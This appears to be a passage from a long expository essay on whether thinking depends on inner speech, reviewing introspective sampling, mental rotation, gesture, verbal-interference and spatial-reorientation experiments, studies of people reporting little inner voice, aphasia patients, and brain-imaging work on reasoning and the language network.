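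More plausibly, sampling misses some inner speech. Hurlburt's interviewers stick to what is obvious to the participant, so they may miss words that are faint or abbreviated. The two methods also cover different stretches of time. A woman who says a few words to herself every minute might reasonably say she does it constantly, but a beep would usually come between her remarks. This could explain some of the gap in answers about how often people talk to themselves, but it is a weaker explanation for answers about what portion of their experience is inner speech.

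Sampling is probably the better guide to what a person experiences at a given instant, because people report on that instant. The size of the gap is less certain, since the 2021 comparison came from the group that developed the method. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015), in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, accept that questionnaires can still be valid without describing experience faithfully. For example, a low score for inner speech might predict how well someone does on a memory task, even if the percentage is wrong.

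### Whether people infer their wordless thoughts

Carruthers accepts that people have thoughts without words or images but denies that these thoughts are conscious. In 1996 he discussed one of Hurlburt's participants, Diane, who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it, and thinking that it was expensive and might go to waste because she didn't normally eat breakfast. Carruthers pointed out that anyone who knew these facts could have guessed her thoughts. He suggested that Diane had guessed them too, so quickly that she mistook her guess for an observation. People do sometimes give mistaken explanations of their own choices without realising that they are guessing.

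Hurlburt and Akhter admit that he might be right, but reply that his argument would work equally well against reports of inner speech, since Diane could just as easily have guessed that she was talking to herself. They say this would have been the more natural guess, because many participants initially believe that thinking without words is impossible. Someone making up a plausible story would be unlikely to choose one she found incredible. In their experience, beginners usually make the opposite mistake and report inner speech that later turns out not to have been there.

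This is a good reply if Diane was guessing what form her thought took, but she may have been guessing only its content. Evelyn might have inferred that she was wondering about the price, which would be natural for someone watching that commercial. When the interviewer asked about words and pictures, she couldn't remember any and said so. She wouldn't have had to choose an implausible story. She might also have had words in mind and forgotten them, since people tend to forget the exact wording of a sentence sooner than its meaning. Taking notes straight after the beep makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

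Hurlburt and Akhter answer that participants experience themselves as thinking, rather than just failing to find words, and that when they find no thought, they say they weren't thinking anything. This distinction counts against explaining the reports as a simple lapse of memory, but the evidence for it comes from the same kind of report that Carruthers doubts.

Carruthers's own evidence has a similar weakness. He recommended looking inward just after having a complete thought, and said that doing so mostly reveals sentences. Hurlburt and Akhter object that a person first has to decide when a thought is complete. She may well decide this in words, which could lead her to notice words when she looks. Sampling with a random beep avoids this problem because she doesn't have to decide when to look.

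The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has broader doubts about introspection. He thinks people can be wrong even about basic features of their current experience, and that their reports may reflect their own theories or what an interviewer seems to expect. Hurlburt thinks a careful method can make the reports accurate enough to be useful. For their 2007 book *Describing Inner Experience?*, they recruited a woman they call Melanie, interviewed her together about her sampled moments, and then argued about what to believe. More interviews seem unlikely to settle the disagreement, because two interviewers can check whether they understood Melanie the same way but not whether her reports were accurate.

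Hurlburt and Akhter concede some of this. They say that a participant who struggles to describe a wordless thought is easy to lead, and that they can't guarantee they have never led one. They note that other participants report such thoughts comfortably, so an interviewer has less reason to push them. Still, Hurlburt and his colleagues have done most of the studies that use the method, and he and Akhter call for others to repeat the work.

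### Faint words or none

Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago. Researchers at Würzburg in Germany reported thoughts without images, while Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell maintained that trained observers could always find at least a faint image if they looked hard enough. The failure to resolve this dispute helped discredit introspection. In 1993, Monson and Hurlburt reexamined the original reports and concluded that people in the two laboratories had mostly described the same experience, but the researchers had interpreted it differently.

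More recently, the philosopher Charles Siewert described a thought he had while walking to a restaurant's cash register. He was thinking that his book had made the world seem full of examples of its topic, just as becoming a parent had made it seem full of babies. He needed several lines to write this down, but the thought took only a couple of moments and, he says, involved no words. William Robinson, another philosopher, says he has had similar experiences, but he believes they consist of a few silent key words, perhaps with a vague sketch or some imagery.

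Siewert clearly didn't recite the whole comparison on the way to the cashier, but he might have had one or two words in mind. Hurlburt and Akhter think it is practically impossible to tell a very faint word from no word at all, and they don't try to. The reports are therefore better evidence that people can think without noticing any words than that no words were there. They do cast doubt on the idea that conscious thinking is always an obvious inner monologue. But Carruthers could still say that Evelyn overlooked a faint word or image.

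### Hadamard's mathematicians

Scientists' descriptions of their own work are the best-known testimony about thinking without words. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard collected many of them for his 1945 book *An Essay on the Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*. He asked mathematicians in America what went on in their minds while they worked, and found that nearly all avoided words and algebraic symbols. Most described vague images. George Pólya was an exception, because he often connected the decisive idea with a well-chosen word or sentence.

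Albert Einstein wrote to Hadamard that words, written or spoken, did not seem to play any role in his thinking. He worked with signs and more or less clear images, which he could reproduce and combine at will. These were visual and, in some cases, muscular. He searched laboriously for words or other conventional signs only at a later stage.

Einstein clearly describes thinking without language before communicating his ideas, but this isn't unsymbolized thinking, because he described images and muscular elements, neither of which Evelyn reported. Einstein was also generalizing from memory about years of work, which Hurlburt's method is meant to avoid. Like Evelyn, he could report only what he had noticed.

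Hadamard's inquiry can't show how common such thinking is, even among mathematicians. He chose whom to ask, he was convinced that he thought without words, and people with something striking to report may have been more likely to answer. But his correspondents were describing long, difficult reasoning, which a beeper will rarely catch in a sample of students. Their testimony also suggests a test that doesn't rely on introspection. If muscular elements help people reason, people should do worse on certain problems when they have to keep their hands still or busy.

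## Experiments on thinking in images, in movement and in words

Experimenters can look for images, movements or words in people's thinking by timing their answers, or by keeping their hands or voices busy and seeing which tasks they do worse.

### Turning shapes in the mind

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so rotation could not make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

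When the objects had the same shape, response times rose in a straight line with the angle between them. People needed about a second when the orientations already matched, and roughly another second for every 60 degrees of difference:

response time in seconds ≈ 1 + (angle in degrees ÷ 60)

A difference of 120 degrees therefore took about three seconds. The participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and their times fit that description. At the same rate, the woman with the sofa would need a second and a half to imagine tipping it onto its back.

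Comparing the objects in words wouldn't obviously produce this line, because a description of an arm, such as "three cubes, a bend, then two more", doesn't get longer when the arm turns. The line makes sense if people imagine the object turning through the orientations in between. In 1976, Lynn Cooper looked for these intermediate stages by having people imagine a shape turning and showing them a test shape partway through. They answered fastest when the test shape appeared at the orientation their imagined shape should have reached by then.

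People probably don't rotate anything much like a flat picture in their minds. Shepard and Metzler's participants took no longer when the object had turned in depth, which changes its outline, than when the drawing had turned on the page. What people rotate may not be visual either. Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback found in 1976 that people who had been blind from an early age also took longer to compare shapes by touch as the angle between them grew.

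Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critic of the idea that people think in pictures, objected that such timings don't show what form a thought takes. People know that real objects take longer to turn further, so they may make an imagined turn take longer too. This explanation is less convincing for Shepard and Metzler's results, because their participants only had to say whether the shapes matched. But a computer could also store an object as a list of coordinates and update them in small steps, and its times would rise with the angle in the same straight line. The experiment is good evidence that people go through intermediate orientations, but it doesn't show whether they represent these as pictures.

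### Rotation without a picture

People with aphantasia, who have little or no voluntary visual imagery, can generally do this task, so it doesn't seem to require a picture in the mind. In 2010 Adam Zeman and colleagues described MX, a man who had lost his imagery after a heart procedure. He could still judge rotated shapes accurately, but his response times didn't rise with the angle in the usual way, which suggests that he had found a different method.

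MX's times were not typical of aphantasia. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested a larger group of people with aphantasia in 2024 and found that the group's response times did rise in a straight line. People with aphantasia were slower than the comparison group but more accurate. They also tended to report analytic strategies, such as comparing the objects part by part, whereas the comparison group more often reported mentally turning the whole object.

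People with aphantasia may solve rotation problems by turning a mental image without being conscious of it, or by keeping track of where an object's parts are without representing what it looks like. Their reports of having no imagery do seem to reflect a real difference in experience. In 2022 Kay and colleagues found that most people's pupils shrank a little when they imagined something bright, but the pupils of people with aphantasia did not. So people can solve rotation problems without experiencing an image, and response times that rise steadily with the angle of rotation don't show that they experienced one. These results don't rule out a role for words, since someone who compares two objects part by part may well be saying "left" and "up" to herself.

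### Thinking with the hands

Einstein told Hadamard that some of the elements he thought with were muscular. Mark Wexler, Stephen Kosslyn and Alain Berthoz reported evidence in 1998 that movement affects mental rotation. They had participants judge rotated shapes while turning a joystick they couldn't see. Participants were faster and made fewer mistakes when the joystick turned the same way as the imagined shape than when it turned the opposite way.

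In a 2011 study by Mingyuan Chu and Sotaro Kita, people encouraged to gesture solved more rotation problems than people who had to keep their hands still or people who could do as they liked. The first group kept its advantage on later problems, when nobody was allowed to gesture. Chu and Kita suggest that people come to do internally what they first did with their hands, much as Vygotsky thought children internalize speech. Movement can therefore help people solve problems, but those who had to keep their hands still also solved some of them.

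Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have mostly studied the gestures that children make while explaining something. In a 1986 study, she and Breckinridge Church asked five- to eight-year-olds whether the amount of water stays the same when someone pours it into a dish of a different shape. A child might say that the amounts differ because one container is taller, while using her hands to show the containers' widths, which she had noticed but didn't mention. In this study and later work on arithmetic, children whose gestures often differed from their words learned more from instruction than other children who had failed the same problems.

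The arithmetic problems looked like this:

> 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5

In the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, the answer is 7, but many eight- to ten-year-olds add up everything before the equals sign and write 12. Because the 5 appears on both sides, a child can find the right answer by adding just the 3 and the 4. A child may describe the wrong method aloud while pointing with two fingers at the 3 and the 4.

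Such gestures might only show that a child is about to learn, so the researchers also tried making children gesture. In a 2007 study, Sara Broaders and colleagues, including Goldin-Meadow, had 106 children solve and explain problems of this kind. They then told some to move their hands while explaining further problems, told others to keep their hands still and gave the rest no instruction. Children told to gesture added more new strategies than the others. Most of these strategies were correct, and the children expressed them only with their hands, often while still getting the answer wrong. In a second experiment with 70 children, those told to gesture also learned more from a later lesson.

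In 2009 Goldin-Meadow, Susan Wagner Cook and Zachary Mitchell taught 128 children to say "I want to make one side equal to the other side." Some learned only these words. Others also learned to make a V with two fingers under the first two numbers and then point at the blank. A third group learned to make the V under the wrong pair of numbers. All the children then had the same lesson, in which the teacher didn't mention grouping. Those who had made the correct gesture solved the most problems afterwards, followed by those who had made the V under the wrong pair and then those who had learned only the words.

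The 2009 study is good evidence that movements can give children an idea that nobody has put into words for them. It doesn't show that the children reasoned without language, because they were talking the whole time and the experimenters had chosen the gesture. A V under two numbers is also a kind of symbol, although it isn't a word. Children who expressed the right strategy only with their hands often couldn't use it to find the answer, so a gesture may reveal a piece of knowledge but not a complete line of thought.

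### Keeping speech busy

Psychologists often test whether people use words in a task by having them speak while they do it, a method called verbal interference. A participant might repeat "the, the, the" or listen to a recording and say each word as she hears it. If she normally talks herself through the task, she should do worse with the interference.

She might also do worse because doing two things at once is hard. Experimenters therefore compare the verbal task with a wordless one, such as tapping a rhythm. If tapping harms her performance just as much, the drop is only weak evidence that she was using language.

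In 2007, Jonathan Winawer and colleagues tested how quickly Russian and English speakers could tell shades of blue apart. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and Russian speakers were quicker when the two shades had different names in Russian. They lost this advantage when they had to remember a string of digits during the task, but not when they had to remember a pattern of squares. English speakers never had the advantage. This suggests that the Russian speakers were using the words as they looked, and that the words had not permanently changed how they saw blue. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* notes that differences between speakers of different languages often disappear under verbal interference, such as the digit task.

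The comparison works only if the verbal and nonverbal tasks are equally demanding. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes a study in which verbal interference harmed people's ability to keep track of what someone wrongly believed, while a nonverbal task did not. When other researchers matched the difficulty of the two tasks more closely, both were similarly disruptive. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* warns that a verbal task may disrupt much more than language, and compares this to talking on a phone while driving, which can impair drivers as badly as alcohol.

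In 2022, Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 papers on verbal interference. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names. It also seems to help them do mental arithmetic and remind themselves what to do next. The review found less evidence that it helps people combine information from different senses, reason about things that are hard to name, or work out what others believe.

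In some experiments, people alternate between adding and subtracting. When they have to remember which operation comes next, they do worse if they are also repeating a word. The repetition does not have this effect when a plus or minus sign shows them which operation to do. They evidently don't need words to subtract, but many of them use words to keep track of which operation comes next.

### The blue wall

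One experiment seemed to show that language does much more than this. In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) proposed that adults use language to combine kinds of information that rats and young children keep apart. They tested 16 students, one at a time, in a white room 1.92 metres long and 1.23 metres wide. Each student watched an experimenter hide keys in one corner, then closed her eyes and turned round at least ten times, until she had lost her bearings. She then opened her eyes and pointed to where she thought the keys were.

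In an all-white rectangular room, the shape narrows the search for the keys to two corners. If the keys are where a long wall meets a short wall on its right, the diagonally opposite corner looks the same. The students chose these two corners about equally often. When the experimenters covered one short wall with blue cloth, the students usually found the correct corner. But when they had to repeat a recording of newspaper articles as they listened to it, they chose between the two corners despite the cloth, as rats and toddlers had done in earlier studies with similar clues.

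Further experiments tested other explanations:

- **General distraction.** Another group of 16 students clapped back a constantly changing rhythm. They did worse than they did with no extra task, but the clapping harmed their use of the blue wall less than repeating speech had harmed another group's.
- **Not noticing the wall.** Twelve students repeated speech while an experimenter hid a sticker directly behind the blue wall or the white wall opposite. The experimenters then moved both walls outside the room. Most students still chose the right wall, so they had noticed its colour and remembered it.
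- **Being lost.** Students who hadn't lost their bearings also failed to combine colour with left and right while repeating speech.

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people combine the two kinds of information in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". If it held up, this result would strongly support Carruthers's suggestion that sentences join the output of separate mental systems.

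It held up only in part when Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the first experiment with 19 students. While repeating speech, the students found the right corner on about 2.7 of 4 trials, compared with 3.3 when they had no extra task. Repeating speech interfered, but they still used the blue wall more often than expected by chance.

Ratliff and Newcombe told another 19 students exactly what the task was and gave them a practice trial, whereas the 1999 experimenters had told people only that they would see something happening and should try to notice it. These 19 students did better than the first group. They found the right corner on about 3.5 of 4 trials while repeating speech and 3.7 without, which was not a reliable difference.

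Ratliff and Newcombe then gave 16 students an extra task that was spatial. They had to picture a large block letter, such as F, and go round its corners in their minds, saying "yes" or "no" to indicate whether each corner was at the top or bottom or, on other trials, at the outer edge. This disrupted the search more than repeating speech had. The students found the correct corner of the room on only about half the trials, as they did in the all-white room.

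Picturing the letter may have interfered more than repeating speech because it was harder, since nobody showed that the two tasks were equally difficult. The practice trial also gave the better-informed students a chance to work out a plan in words before they had to start repeating. But if they did, they could still apply the plan while repeating speech, which the 1999 results had suggested they couldn't do.

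Later work supports the same conclusion. Ratliff and Newcombe re-examined the question in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation* (2008), and Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues compared verbal and spatial tasks in the same kind of experiment in *Spatial reorientation*. In these studies, repeating speech had a weak effect or none, while spatial tasks disrupted the search. Adults also rely more on a coloured wall in a larger room. Toddlers use one when the room is four times as large, and so do several animals that have no language. The claim that people need language to combine shape and colour is therefore probably false. A phrase like "left of the blue wall" may still be a convenient way to remember where something is, especially for people who don't know in advance what they will have to find.

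### What a convincing study would need

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, say that no interference study so far gives unambiguous evidence that people think with words or grammar. They set these conditions for a convincing one:

1. The study includes an extra task without words, and the experimenters check that it is as hard as the verbal task when people do each one by itself.
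2. The verbal task harms the main task reliably more than the wordless task does.
3. The wordless task reliably harms performance on something else, which shows that it can interfere at all.

The 1999 study partly meets these conditions. Repeating speech harmed people's use of the blue wall reliably more than clapping did, but there was little evidence that the two tasks were equally hard. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had 15 students look for a letter L among Ts while they repeated speech, tapped a rhythm or said it aloud as "na, na, na". The three groups did about equally well, but with only five students in each, the test could easily have missed a real difference in difficulty. Since nobody looked for the L without an extra task, the test also couldn't show that the rhythm tasks interfered with anything. Clapping did seem to interfere in the room with the blue wall, but the students always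 did those trials before the ones without clapping, so practice may explain some of their later improvement.

Kean and colleagues also object to the verbal tasks. They say that repeating a syllable or a word mainly occupies brain areas for pronouncing and hearing speech, not those that handle words and grammar. If people do worse at something while doing this, it doesn't show that they needed words and grammar for it. Repeating newspaper articles, as in the 1999 study, probably occupies more of a person's language ability than repeating "the". *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a review of tasks in which people keep repeating something aloud, finds that the tasks vary so much that choosing a suitable one isn't always straightforward.

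The objection matters less for Carruthers's and Bermúdez's views, which concern sentences that a person experiences. A task that blocks the silent voice is a reasonable test of those views even if it leaves grammar alone. It is a poor test of the views of Kompa and the followers of Chomsky, who think that people can use language without any sound. Evans and Brooks's participants, for instance, might have been unknowingly using grammar while they repeated their counting sequence.

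Even a study that met all of Kean and colleagues' conditions wouldn't show that people need language for a task. Someone who loses her place when she can't talk to herself might learn to count on her fingers. Researchers can look for such alternatives by studying people who say they rarely talk to themselves.

### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, drew their participants from 1,037 people who had already filled in a questionnaire about how they think. It asked, for example, whether they thought about problems by having a conversation with themselves. The researchers recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores. The groups were similar in age, gender and education, and everyone did four tasks online.

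In the memory task, people saw five written words one after another and then typed them in order. In the rhyming task, they looked at two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed. In another task, they alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes with a sign or colour as a cue. In the last task, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

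| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable link with inner speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling five unrelated words in order | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes, across all word lists |
| Recalling five similar-sounding words in order | 3.43 | 3.02 | Yes, across all word lists |
| Recognising rhymes with similar spelling (sock, clock) | 92.0% | 84.5% | Yes, across all pairs |
| Recognising rhymes with different spelling (drawer, door) | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes, across all pairs |
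| Alternating between adding and subtracting without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Judging silhouettes of cats and dogs | 95.6% | 95.5% | No |

The silhouette task tested whether inner speech makes people see things more in terms of named categories. Participants took about 80 milliseconds longer on average to tell apart two cats than a cat and a dog. The delay was no larger for people with more inner speech, so either the effect doesn't come from words or people answered too quickly for inner speech to matter.

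Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. They argue that people who report little inner speech aren't just making this up, since they did worse than others on two of four tasks. A general lack of care or attention wouldn't easily explain the results, because they did as well as the others on the remaining two. But both tasks they did worse on depend on how words sound, so the results don't show that people with less inner speech are worse at reasoning.

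The result for adding and subtracting is the most informative about thinking. People with little inner speech did not reliably have trouble with this task, even though interference studies suggest that many people use inner speech to remember which operation comes next. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that they may have learned other strategies. Some participants said they tapped with the index finger for one kind of task and the middle finger for the other, which apparently can work as well as inner speech as a reminder.

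People usually confuse words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "taut", because they remember them partly by their sound. Nedergaard and Lupyan expected that people with less inner speech might do this less. But in the memory test, these people recalled about 0.7 fewer words from the similar-sounding list than from the unrelated list, nearly as large a drop as in the other group. This suggests that they too were turning the written words into some kind of sound, but the evidence is tentative because the study was too small to detect modest differences between the groups.

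In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice*, a commentary in the same journal, Lind (2025) accepts that the study contributes something new but says it does not show that anyone lacks inner speech. He finds no compelling evidence elsewhere either. He is right about this study, because it compared people with less inner speech to people with more. Nedergaard and Lupyan themselves say that many people in the low group reported having some, and they suggest screening more people to find those who report none.

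Hurlburt replied to both papers in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He says the distinction between a valid measure and a faithful description matters here because anendophasia is an experience, not a theoretical construct. If so, a poor score on a rhyming test can't show that someone has no inner speech, however closely the score matches their questionnaire answers. The best evidence would come from carefully sampling many moments of experience in people who say they have no inner speech, though even that would establish only what they experience. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that some people may produce inner speech in the usual way but be less aware of how it sounds.

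Verbal interference could help distinguish these possibilities. People who say they have no inner speech could alternate between adding and subtracting while repeating a word aloud and, for comparison, while doing an equally difficult task that doesn't involve words. If repeating the word hurt their performance as much as it hurts other people's, they would probably be using inner speech they don't notice. If it made little difference, they would more likely be keeping track of which operation comes next in some other way.

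## Reasoning after severe loss of language, and what brain scans add

Repeating a word aloud occupies a person's speech for a few minutes, but she may still have much of her language available for thinking. Some people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, have lost far more and can no longer speak in sentences or understand simple ones. If someone with severe aphasia can still do a certain kind of reasoning, adults don't need the language she has lost for that kind of reasoning.

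Researchers can also scan healthy people. They first locate the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to words and sentence structure. Then they measure how strongly these areas respond while the person solves problems. If the areas respond little or not at all during a task, the task probably doesn't rely on them.

Studies of patients and brain scans of healthy people make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A patient's brain may have adapted since the injury, so that she now reasons in an unusual way, but this isn't a concern when scanning healthy people. Studying patients can show what people can do without the language network, which scans can't. A patient's failure on a task is harder to interpret than a success, because the injury that caused her language loss may also have damaged areas she needs for reasoning.

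### Beliefs and arithmetic without grammar

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a patient who had lost the use of grammar but could still reason about causes and understand that other people can have false beliefs. The patient saw a familiar container with something unexpected inside and understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents. The researchers first trained the patient to understand the test, since they couldn't explain it in words.

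In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) tested another patient, P.H. He had trouble even with embedded clauses, as in "she thinks that the box is empty". But he made almost no mistakes about what other people believed, or on a wordless test of what one person thinks another believes. This is stronger evidence against Bermúdez than the silent cartoons were, because P.H. could not easily have formed the sentences that Bermúdez says people need. Bermúdez could still say that P.H. worked out these beliefs unconsciously.

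Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested arithmetic in three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere. None of the men could build a clause. They understood most individual words, but when they heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", they couldn't reliably choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man.

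The researchers chose arithmetic problems that depend on structure in a similar way. Changing 59 − 13 to 13 − 59 changes the answer, just as changing "The man killed the lion" to "The lion killed the man" changes the meaning. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), the brackets make the answer 6, but someone who ignores them and works from left to right gets 24.

| Test | Guessing would give | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
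| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Matching written sentences to pictures (of 100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (of 60) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtraction, with the larger number first or second (of 40) | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Problems with brackets (of 64) | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made mistakes with brackets, but rarely by working from left to right. S.A. did so four times, P.R. twice and S.O. once. They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When S.O. was asked for ever larger numbers below a limit, he wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then changed the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999, and went back to adding digits. But S.O., a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics, got only 13 of 20 multiplications and 11 of 20 divisions right.

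The men probably weren't calculating in number words. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits only 46% of the time, and S.O. understood only two thirds of the small numbers he read as words. All three understood small numbers perfectly when they saw them as digits, and the arithmetic problems were written in digits. They may still have needed those digits, so the study shows that people can do arithmetic without grammar, but not that they can do it without symbols.

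These results count against Kompa's suggestion that only the speech system gives thoughts a grammatical structure, at least if an arithmetic problem's structure is similar enough to a sentence's. But Varley and colleagues allow for two explanations. Mathematics and language may have separate systems for handling structure, or they may share one that the men could still use for numbers but no longer for sentences. The second explanation would suit followers of Chomsky, who often use "language" to mean something like this shared system.

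### Finding a rule without sentences

S.A. also took part in the study by Kean and colleagues, about two decades later. An infection had damaged his brain when he was 45, and he was now 78. The other patient, G.S., was 50 and had had a stroke at 48. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. For instance, neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin."

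In the main task, the patient saw how a hidden rule changed one list of numbers, and had to work out what the same rule would do to another list:

> [5 7] → [7 5 7]
>
> [8 6 3] → ?

One possible rule is to copy the last number to the front. This correctly turns [5 7] into [7 5 7] and would turn [8 6 3] into [3 8 6 3]. Another rule is to write the list backwards and then go forwards again from the second number. This also turns [5 7] into [7 5 7], but it would turn [8 6 3] into [3 6 8 6 3]. Someone who tries [3 8 6 3] learns that it is wrong and has to look for another rule. The second rule is correct, so [8 4 2] becomes [2 4 8 4 2].

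Other rules added 2 to every number or removed repeated numbers. The patients wrote their answers on paper. They had up to 14 problems for each rule and moved on after four correct answers in a row. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules, and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither did reliably worse than a comparison group of 40 people of similar age, though a test that compares one person with a group can easily miss a modest loss. G.S. sometimes drew diagrams of the rules he had found, including one for reversing the list.

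Both patients also took a standard matrix reasoning test, in which they chose the shape that completed a pattern. S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, which would put both men in roughly the top 4%. Nobody knows how they would have scored before their injuries, but they did very well on the test without grammar.

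The study had only two patients, so it can't show how people with severe aphasia usually reason. Kean and colleagues explain that language loss this severe is rare, and that patients with milder aphasia would be less informative because they might be reasoning with the language they had left. Two cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody can find such rules without working grammar, but healthy people may still sometimes use language to find them.

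The patients couldn't do a task that relied only on deduction (working out what follows from given statements), because the deduction problems were in sentences. Matrix reasoning mixes deduction with induction (finding a general rule from examples). The study's evidence about pure deduction therefore comes only from healthy people.

### What the language network does during reasoning

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 healthy adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Each person first read sentences and lists of made-up words. The researchers defined each person's language network as the areas that responded more to the sentences. They located it separately in each person because its exact location varies and areas with other functions lie close by.

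Fedorenko and colleagues explain why this network is a good place to look for verbal thinking. It responds when people listen, read, watch signing, speak or write. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to such lists than to made-up words, so it seems to handle both grammar and word meanings. If people can reason with grammar but without any sound, as Kompa and the followers of Chomsky think, the network should respond when they do.

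Each comparison in the study paired a task that needed a certain kind of reasoning with a similar task that needed less of it. For rule finding, the easier task was to apply a rule the researchers had already revealed. The table gives the difference in the network's response, as a percentage change in the fMRI signal.

| Comparison | People scanned | Extra response in the language network | Reliable? |
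|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and lists of made-up words | 29 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule and applying a known one | 17 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Harder and easier syllogisms | 23 | −0.04 | No |
| Harder and easier visual patterns | 17 | 0.15 | No |

The network did respond a little more when people were looking for a rule, but the difference was only about a sixth as large as the difference for sentences, and the response was no stronger than when people read made-up words. People may have occasionally said something silently to themselves, such as "backwards", to keep track of what they had tried. The experiments on verbal interference suggest that people often use words this way, but S.A. and G.S. could find most of the rules without forming sentences.

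The syllogisms are more complicated because they were in words. A syllogism in this study had two premises and a conclusion, and people judged whether the conclusion followed. The easier ones worked like this:

> If the box is heavy, then it isn't red. The box is heavy. So it isn't red.

This has the form "if P, then Q; P; so Q", which logicians call modus ponens. The harder ones worked like this:

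> If the box is heavy, then it isn't red. The box is red. So it isn't heavy.

This form, "if P, then Q; not Q; so not P," is called modus tollens. To see that the conclusion follows, a person has to notice that a heavy red box would contradict the first premise.

Both kinds strongly activated the language network, about as much as ordinary sentences did, because people have to read a worded problem before they can reason about it. The harder syllogisms took people longer and led to more mistakes, but they didn't produce the stronger response we would expect if the network were doing the deduction.

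Such a strong response to reading might make a small increase hard to detect, but the harder visual patterns, which had no words, didn't produce a reliable increase either. The network also responded just as strongly to syllogisms with nonsense words, such as "If the tep is ag", as to those with real words. Kean and colleagues suggest that people treated the real words as placeholders too. On this account, people used language to work out how the statements were related, then used other parts of the brain to reason about those relations.

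Monti and Osherson similarly argue in *Logic, language and the brain* that language plays a role in deduction only in an initial stage, when people turn a worded problem into a nonverbal form.

Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, had tried to separate the two stages by comparing logical arguments with arguments that depend on grammar. One logical argument went from "If both X and Z then not Y" to "If Y then either not X or not Z." One grammatical argument went from "It was X that Y saw Z take" to "Z was seen by Y taking X." The grammatical argument requires the reader to recognise that both sentences describe the same event.

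Fifteen people judged whether the conclusions followed. At other times, they judged only whether the sentences in such arguments were grammatical. Subtracting the brain activity during this second task removes most of the effect of reading. The remaining activity for the grammatical arguments included the usual language areas. The logical arguments produced no extra activity in these areas, but they did produce it in two areas of the frontal lobe.

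Kean and colleagues are cautious about this study because its grammatical task probably also engages brain areas that respond to mental effort in general. They count *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee and colleagues, 2023), which used magnetic stimulation instead of scanning, as further evidence for the same separation.

Not all the evidence from scans agrees. According to the review *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, Goel and Dolan found more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus during deduction than during induction. This region includes Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, but also areas that do other things. In the study by Monti and colleagues, logical and grammatical arguments both activated part of this region, but the two peaks were about 2 cm apart. Activity in this region is therefore weak evidence for verbal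 thinking unless researchers have located each person's language areas first.

### Which areas do the reasoning

If the language network isn't doing the reasoning, an obvious candidate is the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active in many kinds of difficult task. It responded strongly when people were finding rules or solving the harder patterns. But it responded no more to the harder syllogisms than to the easier ones, even though people clearly found them harder.

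Kean and colleagues conclude that deduction relies on more specialised areas. When they searched the whole brain, they found several frontal and parietal areas that responded more to the harder syllogisms. Coetzee and Monti had reported in 2018 that deduction involves different areas from those that respond to difficulty in general.

It is still unclear why deduction is separate. Kean and colleagues say the reason may be the content and structure of the problems, or the mental operations they require. Finding a rule requires making guesses and dropping the ones that fail, whereas judging a syllogism only requires working out what the given premises imply. The visual patterns need both kinds of reasoning, and the guesswork might explain why they engaged the multiple demand network.

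### The wider pattern, and good language with poor reasoning

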